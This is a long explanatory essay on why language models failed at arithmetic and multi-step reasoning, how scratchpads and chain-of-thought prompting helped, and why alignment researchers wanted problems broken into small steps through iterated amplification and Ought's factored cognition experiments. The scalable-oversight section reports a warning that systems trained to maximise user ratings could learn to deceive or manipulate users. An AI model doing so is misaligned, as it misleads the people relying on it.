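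Self-conditioning begins only after a model has made a mistake, so it can't explain the first mistake or lower the chance of a flawless run (pⁿ). It matters more for long jobs in which the model could otherwise recover, or in which a mostly correct result is still useful.

Written reasoning removed the effect in the newer models that Sinha and colleagues tested, and it greatly increased how many steps they could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four additions in a turn without a chain of thought, while R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 steps and GPT-5 over 2,100. These are models from 2025 on a very simple task, but compounding error alone doesn't easily explain the difference between DeepSeek's two models. Four steps leave little room for errors to compound, so DeepSeek-V3's failure looks more like a limit on how much it could do before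 it had to answer.

### Familiar numbers and tokens

A correct sum doesn't prove that a model can add. The sum may have been in its training data, or the numbers may have appeared there so often that the model can answer correctly without a general method for addition.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and two smaller GPT-Neo models. They couldn't use GPT-3 because OpenAI hadn't released its training data. EleutherAI, which made GPT-J and GPT-Neo, had published the 800 gigabytes of text it used, so the researchers could count how often each number occurred there.

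They then asked questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" and compared accuracy on the most common tenth of the numbers with accuracy on the least common tenth. For conversions between units of time, they counted how often the number occurred near the unit. GPT-J got these results with 16 solved examples in the prompt:

| Task | Average accuracy | Lead of the most common tenth over the least common |
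|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.6% | 16.4 points |
| Multiplication | 40.9% | 73.3 points |
| Minutes to seconds | 58.4% | 82.7 points |
| Years to months | 56.7% | 58.7 points |
| Decades to years | 100% | 0 points |

With two solved examples, GPT-J was more than 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by the rarer number 23. Even the rarer numbers in the study appeared millions of times in the training text. The model's advantage with common numbers has one exception, converting decades to years, where it only has to add a zero and seems to have learned that rule properly.

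Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the difference. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easier to multiply, which might account for part of it. But a 73-point gap is very large, and ease of calculation doesn't explain well why accuracy differs between 23 and 24.

Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for their test sums, to check whether it had memorised them, and found very few. Razeghi and colleagues object that a search for whole sums misses simpler patterns, such as how often a single number occurs. I think GPT-3 probably hadn't memorised most of the sums it solved, but that doesn't show it had learned a method that works for any numbers.

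In an informal trial, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning*, asked GPT-3 for 12345678 + 87654321, and it correctly answered 99999999. When they removed the last digit of the second number, making the sum 12345678 + 8765432, GPT-3 still answered 99999999 instead of 21111110. The first sum's neat pattern makes it likely to appear online, and Wang and colleagues guess that the model remembered it. This single example shows that such errors happened but not how often.

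Their main experiment is more systematic, though it uses BART, an older and much smaller model. They fine-tuned BART on sums in which both numbers and the answer had three digits, and it reached 100 percent on new sums of that kind. Then they changed the lengths:

- When at least one of the numbers had two digits, as in 50 + 170, BART got 15 of 1,500 sums right.
- When two three-digit numbers had a four-digit answer, as in 500 + 600, it got none of 1,500 right.

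BART saw only three-digit answers in this training, so it may have learned that answers always have three digits. But someone who looked only at its perfect score would have concluded that it could add.

#### How tokens divide a number

Tokenisation also makes arithmetic harder. GPT-3's tokeniser represents many common numbers as single tokens and splits others into pieces, so two numbers of the same length may be split in different places. The network has to learn which digits each token contains and which digits belong in the same column. A person adding numbers printed as arbitrary symbols for "41", "251" and "8" would also find it hard to line up the digits.

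In *An amusing new twist on GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic*, a user on OpenAI's forum tried to get around this by spelling out the columns, asking for the sum of "4 thousand 3 hundred 9 tens and 6" and "5 thousand 9 hundred 4 tens and 7". GPT-3 answered 10 thousand, 3 hundred, 13 tens and 13, which is 10,443. The correct answer is 10,343. GPT-3 added the units and the tens correctly, but it carried a hundred from the tens without removing it from the 13 tens, so it counted that hundred twice. In this case, GPT-3 failed at carrying even though the columns were clear.

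Wang and colleagues put spaces between the digits in BART's input, which should have removed most of the difficulty caused by tokenisation, but BART still failed on lengths it hadn't been trained on. So tokenisation is unlikely to be the main reason GPT-3 failed on longer sums, though it probably made GPT-3's arithmetic worse.

#### The right operation with the wrong numbers

Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection of Thought*, found a similar weakness in code-davinci-002, the base of the GPT-3.5 series. Its accuracy fell sharply when the problems had larger numbers, more decimal places or more numbers per calculation, even with 10 to 20 solved examples in the prompt.

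They then took advantage of the model's skill with small numbers. Suppose a word problem requires 10,477 − 7,459. Their program replaces these with small numbers such as 10 and 7, and the model answers 3. After several replacements, the program finds the formula that fits all the answers, here subtraction, and applies it to the original numbers to get 3,018. This improved results on several tests of numerical reasoning. The method could only work if the model could often identify the operation a problem needed but couldn't carry it out on unfamiliar numbers.

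### Combining steps and choosing between them

GPT-3 got 21 percent of problems such as 6 + (4 × 8) right, and compounding error doesn't explain this well. If both operations were equally reliable, each would have to succeed about 46 percent of the time, since 0.46² is about 0.21. But GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost without error. Unless it was very bad at single-digit multiplication, much of the difficulty must have come from doing two operations in one answer.

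A similar problem occurs with facts. A model may correctly state that Jane Austen wrote *Emma* and that Austen was born in 1775, but still give the wrong year when asked when the author of *Emma* was born. Press and colleagues (2022) called this the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports that Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and found that the models consistently failed to combine two facts they could recall separately.

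The 2025 paper defines the gap with two functions. Let x be the book, f(x) its author and g(f(x)) the author's year of birth. The gap is the proportion of examples in which the model correctly gets from x to f(x) and from f(x) to g(f(x)), but fails to get from x to g(f(x)). The paper confirms the finding in newer models, including some from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, and on a wider range of tasks, such as giving the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

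The compositionality gap is more informative than a low score on two-step questions, because it excludes cases in which the model didn't know one of the facts. The model could still fail because it has too few layers. To answer directly, the network has to identify Austen early enough for a later layer to find her year of birth. It can't use the layers that could supply the year if they run before it has identified her. Writing "Jane Austen" first would solve this, because the name then becomes part of the input to the next forward pass.

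#### Valid steps in the wrong direction

A model that writes out its steps also has to choose which steps to write. Saparov and He (2022) studied this in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, using simple logic problems. One prompt states, among other things, that cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, carnivores are mammals, and Fae is a cat. The model has to judge whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. The proof goes from cat to carnivore to not herbivorous. A step from carnivore to mammal is valid but leads away from the answer.

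A program generated the problems, so another program could check each of the model's written steps. Most problems used invented words such as "wumpus" to keep the model from relying on facts about animals learned in training.

#### What went wrong in the proofs

Saparov and He tested several versions of GPT-3, and only text-davinci-002 did better than chance. It handled proofs of one and three steps well. On five-step proofs with invented words, its accuracy fell to chance when the prompt stated the facts in the reverse of the order the proof needed. Yet 93.2 percent of its steps in the five-step problems with invented words were strictly valid. At that rate, about 70 percent of five-step chains would contain only strictly valid steps (0.932⁵).

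The main difficulty was choosing which step to take. In most incorrect proofs, the first departure from the correct solution was a valid step that didn't help. Text-davinci-002 sometimes returned to the correct solution, so mistakes weren't always final, contrary to what Cobbe and colleagues argued and what the simple pⁿ formula assumes. But the longer it went without returning, the less likely it was to do so.

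When problems used real categories and true statements, text-davinci-002 did much better, and its accuracy didn't fall between three steps and five. It could skip steps by using facts it had learned in training. Saparov and He tried prompting with examples that showed a search backing out of a wrong turn, and sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer, but the model still had trouble choosing a path.

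The study covers one rule of logic and proofs of at most five steps, so text-davinci-002 might have behaved differently on other kinds of reasoning. Mathematical proofs usually offer many more possible steps at each point, which would make the right one harder to choose.

Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have often mistaken failures to carry out a plan for failures to reason or plan. That is plausible for long, repetitive tasks, but it doesn't fit Saparov and He's results, where the model usually carried out each step correctly but chose the wrong steps. The Blocksworld failures probably involved both problems, since text-davinci-002 did badly even when the prompt supplied the actions.

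## Did a wrong answer mean the ability was missing, and did writing out the steps recover it?

Every score so far depends on the prompt as well as the model, and rewording a question can change the answer. In the summer of 2020, some of GPT-3's first users took its mistakes as evidence that it understood nothing. Others replied that these critics had written bad prompts. During the same weeks, players of a text adventure game found that the model could solve arithmetic problems it usually got wrong if they had a fictional character explain the steps. Researchers later tested this effect properly, on several models and kinds of problem.

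### The dispute of 2020

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the programmer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 many questions in a standard question-and-answer format. It did well on ordinary trivia. It correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes, but it also answered that Lacker's foot has two eyes. He also gave it small puzzles in which it had to identify what was left in a box after someone put several things in and took one out. He concluded that it had trouble keeping track of more than one or two objects.

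The broadest criticism came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they gave the model the beginnings of short stories to continue. In one, you pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with a stained suit go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more".

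OpenAI hadn't given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. They published all 157 results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*: 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They rightly called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the questions to be hard, tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered sensibly. They kept no record of how many they dropped.

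Most of the prompts were run twice, once at temperature 0 and once at Summers-Stay's preferred settings, which included a temperature of 0.7. Whether GPT-3 passed sometimes depended on the settings. In one story, your mother was in Barcelona and your father was in Tokyo when you were born. GPT-3 continued that you were born in Barcelona at temperature 0, but in Tokyo at the other settings. A single answer, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence of what the model can do.

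Some of the successes look doubtful too. The list includes versions of the cranberry juice story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant, and at temperature 0, GPT-3 wrote that you end up in hospital in each of them. Marcus and Davis counted those answers as successes. But GPT-3 wrote that you die in the grape juice version, the only one of the four with a harmless addition. It may have given all four stories a bad ending because they sound ominous, regardless of the ingredient.

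#### The defence: a bad prompt can hide an ability

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, answered the complaints about nonsense questions with a longer prompt. He argued that GPT-3 produces a likely continuation of the text, not necessarily a correct answer, so a silly question will most likely get a silly answer unless the prompt establishes that the AI in the conversation may reject questions. His prompt had the AI answer sensible questions normally and reply "yo be real" to nonsense. With this prompt, GPT-3 rejected many questions of the kind it had answered for Lacker.

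Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who had experimented with GPT-3 at length, argues in *NN Inner Monologue*, his page on step-by-step prompting, that sampling can show "the presence of knowledge but not the absence". When GPT-3 gives a wrong answer, the prompt may have been unclear, or the program may have sampled an unlucky token. When it reliably gives right answers under some other wording, the knowledge probably comes from the model, unless the prompt supplied it.

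Marcus and Davis had anticipated this. They reported that GPT-3 correctly treated the grape juice as harmless when the prompt presented the story as a multiple-choice question, under an introduction about safe and dangerous mixtures. But they objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. Rewording the prompt until the answer is right is only possible for someone who already knows that grape juice is harmless.

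That is a strong objection to relying on GPT-3, but a weaker one to the claim that it had abilities some prompts failed to bring out. The reworded test proves little either way, because it offers two options and a guess is right half the time. Marcus and Davis don't report trying the same wording with bleach, which would have shown whether the model could tell the drinks apart.

Under a strict reading of Branwen's principle, no number of failures could show that a model lacks an ability, because somebody might still find a better prompt. A fairer test would fix the prompt in advance and try it on many questions that weren't used to write it.

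One attempt to recover a missing ability partly succeeded. GPT-3 had scored 49.4 percent on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, with Brown and colleagues' prompts. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a reading list on Branwen's site, includes a 2020 experiment by Brockman whose title gives a score of 69 percent on the development questions. The two scores come from different questions, and Brockman may have fitted the prompt to the development questions, which people use to adjust their methods. Still, a gap of about 20 points is hard to explain by these differences alone.

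#### Reynolds and McDonell on prompts

Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell (2021) developed the defenders' argument in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They claimed that the solved examples in a few-shot prompt often help the model locate a task it already learned in training, rather than teach it the task, and that a well-written instruction can do the same, sometimes better. On French-to-English translation, their zero-shot prompts did much better than the one Brown and colleagues had used.

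They also thought that GPT-3 often went wrong by answering too early. One of their prompts defines f(x) as x × x, asks for f(f(3)), and adds "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." The model can then write that f(3) is 9 before it has to produce 81. This was a single unscored demonstration, but the added sentence contains no information about the problem. If it changes the answer, the model must already have had what it needed to reach the new one.

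### AI Dungeon and the question of credit

Players of AI Dungeon had been doing something similar since July 2020. In the game, the player types what their character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. Its most capable setting, Dragon, ran on GPT-3, so people could use the model without an invitation from OpenAI.

According to *NN Inner Monologue*, Dragon failed most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication, when players only asked for the answer. But players could get it to solve them by starting a dialogue with a character who worked through the problem step by step. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists some of the surviving evidence, including tweets from July 17 and threads on 4chan, an anonymous internet forum. In one thread, the character is Holo, a wise wolf from a Japanese novel series.

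These reports need some caution because people post the conversations that go well, and nobody recorded how many went badly. The game was also more about telling a good story than getting sums right. In one session, a player offered a character named Bob $1,000 to say how many letters are in the word "apple". Bob said six, and the game narrated that he was right and that the player had paid him.

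Even so, the players had found something that OpenAI could not have found with its own arithmetic tests, because in all ten the model answered directly, without writing out the steps.

Branwen writes in *NN Inner Monologue* that others later "rediscovered" the method, first at EleutherAI and then in several academic groups, under names such as scratchpad and chain of thought. Alex Reisner, a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, went further in *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI "Reasoning"* (April 2026), claiming that the AI industry is just copying a trick that 4chan gamers invented in 2020.

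The players seem to have been among the first to get a general language model to work through sums by prompting alone. But in 2017, Ling and colleagues had already trained a model to write step-by-step explanations for algebra word problems, in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*. Nobody in the 4chan threads measured how much the steps helped or when they made things worse, which turned out to be the harder part.

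Reisner's claim about the industry is also too simple. Developers train reasoning models to write long reasoning and reward them for correct answers, and the players did neither. They have a better claim to the prompting method than to the reasoning models that came later.

### Scratchpads

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) tested written steps in a fixed format rather than a conversation. They had noticed that large models could write short programs but often couldn't predict what those programs would return. They blamed this partly on the fixed amount of computation in a forward pass. They changed the task rather than the network, training models to write intermediate results before the answer.

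For 29 + 57, the training example follows the method that children learn at school:

- Copy the sum and set the carry to 0.
- Add 9 and 7 to get 16, write 6 and set the carry to 1.
- Add 2, 5 and the carry to get 8, put it in front of the 6 and set the carry back to 0.
- Write the answer, 86.

Spaces between the digits make each digit a separate token. A model that answers an addition problem directly has to write the leftmost digit first, but whether that digit is, say, 7 or 8 can depend on a carry from a column it hasn't written yet. In a ten-digit sum, the first digit can depend on carries from all nine columns to its right. A model that writes out the steps first has almost nothing left to calculate by the time it reaches the answer.

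Nye and colleagues also hoped that written steps would stop small errors from building up. Inside the network, an intermediate result is a set of continuous values that may be slightly off. Once the model writes the result down as a digit, the next step starts from an exact number, though that number may still be wrong.

#### Sums longer than the training examples

They fine-tuned models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. Above a certain size, models that wrote out the steps in a scratchpad learned to add numbers of this length, while models that answered directly failed even at the largest size. On numbers with nine and ten digits, longer than any in the training examples, the models that answered directly failed completely. The scratchpad models got some of these sums right, and larger models did better.

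This is encouraging, because a model that has only memorised sums or learned a rule for one length should fail on longer ones, as BART did. But ten digits isn't far beyond eight. In later tests on sums of up to 30 digits, Qian and colleagues found that writing out the steps raised accuracy but didn't make the answers reliable.

The scratchpad models might have done better because their training examples contained more information. To check this, Nye and colleagues took a model trained with a scratchpad and trained it further to answer directly. It gained no significant benefit from its earlier training, so seeing the steps during training wasn't enough and the model had to write them out. Bai and colleagues' two-layer multiplication network was an exception to this.

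#### Polynomials

The next task was to evaluate polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. The scratchpad has a line for each term, giving −7, 7 and 5, and then the total, which is 5. Nye and colleagues kept the coefficients and the value of x between −10 and 10, and tested two models on 2,000 problems:

| Model | Direct answering | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| 137 billion parameters, four solved examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
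| 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 50.7% |

The few-shot result bears most directly on the dispute of 2020, because only the prompt changed. The same model solved more than twice as many problems, so some of its earlier wrong answers didn't mean that the ability was missing. But it still got four problems out of five wrong. The smaller model did far better after fine-tuning, which suggests that the larger one lacked practice as well as room to write out the steps.

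#### Predicting what a program returns

The most ambitious test used Python programs. Its scratchpad contains a trace, which lists each line of code as it runs, along with the value of every variable at that point. One of the test programs doubles the number 8 twice. Its trace shows the value going from 8 to 16 to 32 while a second variable counts down to stop the loop.

A model with 137 billion parameters predicted the results of 200 simple, computer-generated programs of this kind. With three solved examples in its prompt, it was right in 11 percent of cases when it answered directly and in 26.5 percent when it wrote out a trace first. After fine-tuning, it scored 20 percent answering directly and 41.5 percent with a trace.

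The 26.5 percent was almost recorded as zero. The model was supposed to name the result "output" in the last line of a trace, but it kept using the variable's old name. The scoring program marked all these answers wrong until Nye and colleagues changed the rule to accept them. Someone who saw only the first score would have concluded that the model couldn't trace programs at all.

Programs written by people were harder, and direct answering did better at first. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned one model to answer directly and another to write traces, using 374 programming problems with three inputs each. They tested both on 212 other problems whose traces fit in the 512 tokens the model could write. They counted a problem as solved only if all three results were right. Direct answering solved 10.3 percent of the problems, compared with 5.1 percent for writing traces.

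The order changes if each result counts separately, as the first row of this table shows. More training data then put the scratchpad ahead on both measures:

| Training data | Direct, all three right | Scratchpad, all three right | Direct, single results | Scratchpad, single results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 374 problems | 10.3% | 5.1% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| With 17,000 more programs | 5.1% | 17.3% | 12.3% | 35.5% |
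| With two further datasets | not tested | 26.6% | not tested | 46.0% |

In the first experiment, the scratchpad model got slightly more results right, but the correct results were spread over more problems. Nye and colleagues don't explain why it did so poorly. Traces are long and unusual texts, and about 1,100 examples may have been too few for the model to learn them.

The 17,000 extra programs came from the model itself. It wrote 80 attempts at each training problem, and a computer ran them and recorded the traces. Many attempts didn't solve their problem, but that didn't matter because a wrong program still has a correct trace. It's less clear why direct answering got worse with the same programs.

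Learning to trace made the model worse at solving programming problems. After the last round of training, it solved 54 percent of them when given 80 attempts at each, compared with 62 percent for the original model. Someone also had to design the right working for every new task. Nye and colleagues suggested that a model could instead learn to use the scratchpad by reinforcement learning, with correct answers earning a smaller reward the longer the scratchpad was. Developers later used reinforcement learning on written reasoning to produce reasoning models.

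### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei and colleagues did without both the fine-tuning and the special format. They wrote solutions to eight word problems in ordinary English and put them in the prompt ahead of the question. For comparison, they gave the model prompts with solved examples that contained only answers. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, the effect depended heavily on the model:

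| Model | Parameters | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| text-davinci-002 | undisclosed | 15.6% | 46.9% |

With only eight examples in its prompt, the largest PaLM slightly beat the previous best score of 55 percent, which had required a fine-tuned GPT-3 and a separate verifier.

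Small models gained nothing from writing out the steps. Their solutions were fluent but made no sense, and led them to wrong answers. This probably explains why Hendrycks and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model had lost accuracy when it wrote out solutions to competition problems.

Wei and colleagues say written steps begin to help at about 100 billion parameters, and *NN Inner Monologue* puts the threshold above 80 billion. Neither figure fits PaLM, because written steps already tripled its score at 62 billion. LaMDA was more than twice that size and gained less, so training data must matter as well as size. The threshold applies only to prompting, since the scratchpad models that learned addition by fine-tuning had at most a billion parameters.

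#### Tests of why it worked

A longer answer differs from a short one in several ways, so Wei and colleagues tried three other prompts to find out which difference mattered:

- The model wrote only an equation before its answer, without any explanation in words.
- It wrote a row of dots, as many as the equation would have had characters.
- It gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards.

None of these did much better than direct answering on GSM8K. The dots gave the model extra forward passes but no useful text, so extra computation didn't help by itself. Reasoning written after the answer can't affect that answer, but this format would still have helped if the worked examples worked only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. The equation did help on easier problems with one or two steps. On GSM8K, turning the story into an equation is often the hard part, and the model seems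 to have needed to reason in words to do it.

The dots control is weaker evidence than the other two. LaMDA had never trained on text in which a row of dots stands for a calculation, so its training gave it no basis for using dots that way.

Written steps also helped with problems longer than those in the examples. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of each word in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The examples all used two-word names. On four-word names, the largest PaLM scored 0 percent when it answered directly and 63 percent when it used a chain of thought. The model wrote down each word's last letter and then joined them, much as the scratchpad models did with columns of digits.

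The wording of the worked examples still mattered. Wei and colleagues had different people write them, and each person's examples beat direct answering. But on the coin puzzle, LaMDA got 99.6 percent right with one person's examples and 71.4 percent with another's. Both sets were correct, and someone who had tried only the second would have underestimated the model by 28 points.

### "Let's think step by step"

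In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues left out the examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model continue. Then they sent the question and the model's reasoning back in a second call, with a short phrase to prompt the final answer.

Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. On MultiArith, a set of easier word problems that take several steps, accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. Eight solved examples that gave only the answers helped less than that one sentence, bringing MultiArith accuracy to about 34 percent. Eight examples with written reasoning brought it to 93 percent.

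Kojima and colleagues also compared different sentences on MultiArith. These are some of them:

| Sentence added to the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think. | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

Reynolds and McDonell had used the second sentence a year earlier. The last two did about as well as no sentence, so adding just any text would not have helped.

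Marcus and Davis had objected that nobody could know in advance which wording would work. For this kind of problem, there was now a good but incomplete answer. Adding the same sentence to every question raised scores on several arithmetic tests and on tasks such as joining letters, and a user could do this without knowing the solution. But leaving out "step by step" lowered the score by 21 points, which a user who hadn't read the paper had no way to predict.

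### What written steps didn't fix

The largest PaLM still got 43 percent of GSM8K problems wrong with a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions. A little under half were nearly right, with a calculation error, a misplaced number or a missing step. The rest showed a misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent. A calculator would fix some of the nearly right solutions, but writing more steps wouldn't obviously help with the rest.

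Writing out the steps did little for commonsense reasoning. Kojima and colleagues found no gain on their two commonsense tests. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models, and found that writing out the steps helped mostly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

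That doesn't explain most of Marcus and Davis's examples. Someone who knows that grape juice is a drink doesn't need to calculate anything to see that the cranberry juice is safe. If GPT-3 did have the ability to answer correctly, writing out the steps wasn't the obvious way to recover it. The prompting experiments support the defenders on arithmetic and on puzzles with clear steps, where a model that failed with one prompt often succeeded with another. They provide much less evidence about whether GPT-3 understood its own stories.

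These results also don't quite show what the original GPT-3 could do. Some of the most striking came from text-davinci-002, which may have learned to work through problems from its later training on code and demonstrations. The polynomial test is closer to the 2020 dispute because it used a model trained only to predict web pages and dialogue. Writing out the steps helped that model too, but much less.

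The larger argument about whether language models reason has continued since GPT-3. In May 2026, a reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions this result but still calls the science of AI reasoning far from settled. Marcus and Davis's claim that GPT-3 never infers anything would be very hard to defend for a model like that, whatever one thinks "understanding" requires.

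Newer models still depend on writing out their steps. Woodruff and colleagues (2026) estimated the length of problem that the leading models can solve without a chain of thought. According to the summary in the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, the models solve problems about three minutes long half the time.

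## Why did alignment researchers want problems broken into small steps?

AI Dungeon's players had characters write out steps because it got them better answers. Some alignment researchers had wanted problems broken into small steps since at least 2018 because they expected AI systems to do work that nobody could judge as a whole, and they hoped people could still judge it piece by piece.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe this as a training problem. A system can learn a task only if it gets some signal of how well it is doing. A program can provide that signal in Go by checking who won, and a person can provide it for image labelling by supplying the right answers. But nobody can reliably tell which of two designs for a city's transit system is better by looking at them, and waiting to see how one turns out may take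 ten years.

When developers can't measure what they want, they often measure something close to it, such as how satisfied users say they are. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system trained to maximise such ratings could end up deceiving or manipulating users, and more capable systems would be better at this. A better model could remove one reason for small steps, GPT-3's trouble with sums, but it would strengthen this one. Researchers call the general problem of supervising increasingly capable systems scalable oversight.

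### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues proposed a training method called iterated amplification. A person breaks a question into useful subquestions, gets an answer to each from a copy of an AI system, and combines the answers. The method then trains the system to produce the combined answer by itself. With copies of the improved system, the person can answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

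Four processes run at the same time:

- H answers sample questions with X's help, while a program records the subquestions, X's replies and H's final answers.
- A second model, H′, trains on these records to imitate H's decisions.
- H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
- X trains on those questions and final answers.

H′ is meant to save human time. It only has to learn to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve whole problems.

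One of the paper's five test tasks shows how the method builds on itself. A rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the task is to find where an item ends up after, say, 50 applications of the rule. H can look up a single application. At the start X answers at random, but H can work out two or three applications without it. Once X has learned those, H can get up to seven by asking X for three applications, then three more from there, and looking up the last one. The next three rounds reach 15, 31 and 63.

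X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. Amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, while the model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples.

However, H in these experiments was a short program, not a person. Christiano and colleagues say their results don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems. To support that idea, they argue that organisations often outperform individuals, and that copies of one system should be easier to coordinate than employees because they have no conflicting interests and can work one after another. Even very inefficient teamwork would be enough, because X can learn from ten copies if together they do even slightly better than one.

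The finished X answers in one go, without subquestions, and may work in a completely different way from the person who trained it. So iterated amplification doesn't produce reasoning that anyone can read. Any confidence in X must come from how developers trained it, or from further checks. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that many of its proposals use the amplification framework. It describes a version with such a check, in which a person helped by the model inspects it whenever its training target changes.

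### Fifteen minutes and 100 copies

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, set out to test an assumption made by Christiano and colleagues. Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) describes a project to find out whether people can answer difficult questions by factored cognition, where each person sees only a small piece of the problem.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. That's enough time to look up facts and do some calculations, but not to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Suppose you can hand tasks to 100 copies of yourself, who also get 15 minutes each but work so fast that you see their answers immediately. Together they have 25 hours. If each of them can call on 100 more copies, the second layer adds 2,500 hours, and a third adds 250,000, or more than 28 years of continuous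 work.

But each copy has at most 15 minutes, so none can learn the physics either. The hours help only if someone can divide the question into parts that a newcomer can handle, and combine the answers without understanding the whole. Ought left open which problems can be handled this way.

The short time limit also makes training data easier to collect. Ought wanted to train models to imitate how people think, which requires many recorded examples, and recording people doing small, explicit tasks is much easier than recording years of deliberation.

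Early trials were slow. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes seven online sessions with 7 to 10 people each. In six of them, the groups answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In most sessions, each person had about 90 seconds per piece of work. The groups needed at least one to two hours for questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes, and they solved only a few in their one-hour sessions. Ought thought they would have solved most of them with more time, and judged factored cognition to be "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

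### The film review experiment

In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, Ought published its most careful test, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, in which people checked an argument instead of finding an answer themselves.

An expert working for Ought read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built the best case for the claim, even if it was false. The case was a tree, with the claim at the top, subclaims below it, and short quotations from the review under each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

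The judges didn't see the review, and each judgment covered a single step. Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotations. Each tree also had two simpler versions for comparison. Depth 0 was the claim alone, depth 1 was the claim with quotations but no subclaims, and depth 2 was the full version.

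Ought made 51 trees and analysed the 49 for which at least four people had judged every step. Of these, 24 had true claims and 25 had false ones. People made 2,722 judgments in all, including 1,552 on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees.

Ought used a percentile and a threshold to turn the judges' estimates into a verdict. A step failed if the chosen percentile of its estimates fell below the threshold. For example, if four judges gave a step 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the 25th percentile would be 17.5 percent, and the step would fail at a threshold of 23 percent. If any step failed, the whole tree failed, and Ought's method classified the claim as false.

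In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. Ought cared most about precision because it most wanted to avoid accepting false claims.

| Tree depth | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fitted) | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
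| 1 (fitted) | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 (fitted) | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

For the rows marked "fitted", Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with precision above 0.80. At depth 2, these settings accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, and rejected 14 other true claims. The precision of 0.91 is based on only 11 trees, and accepting one more false claim would have lowered it to 0.83. Calling every claim false would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

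#### Why the method was brittle

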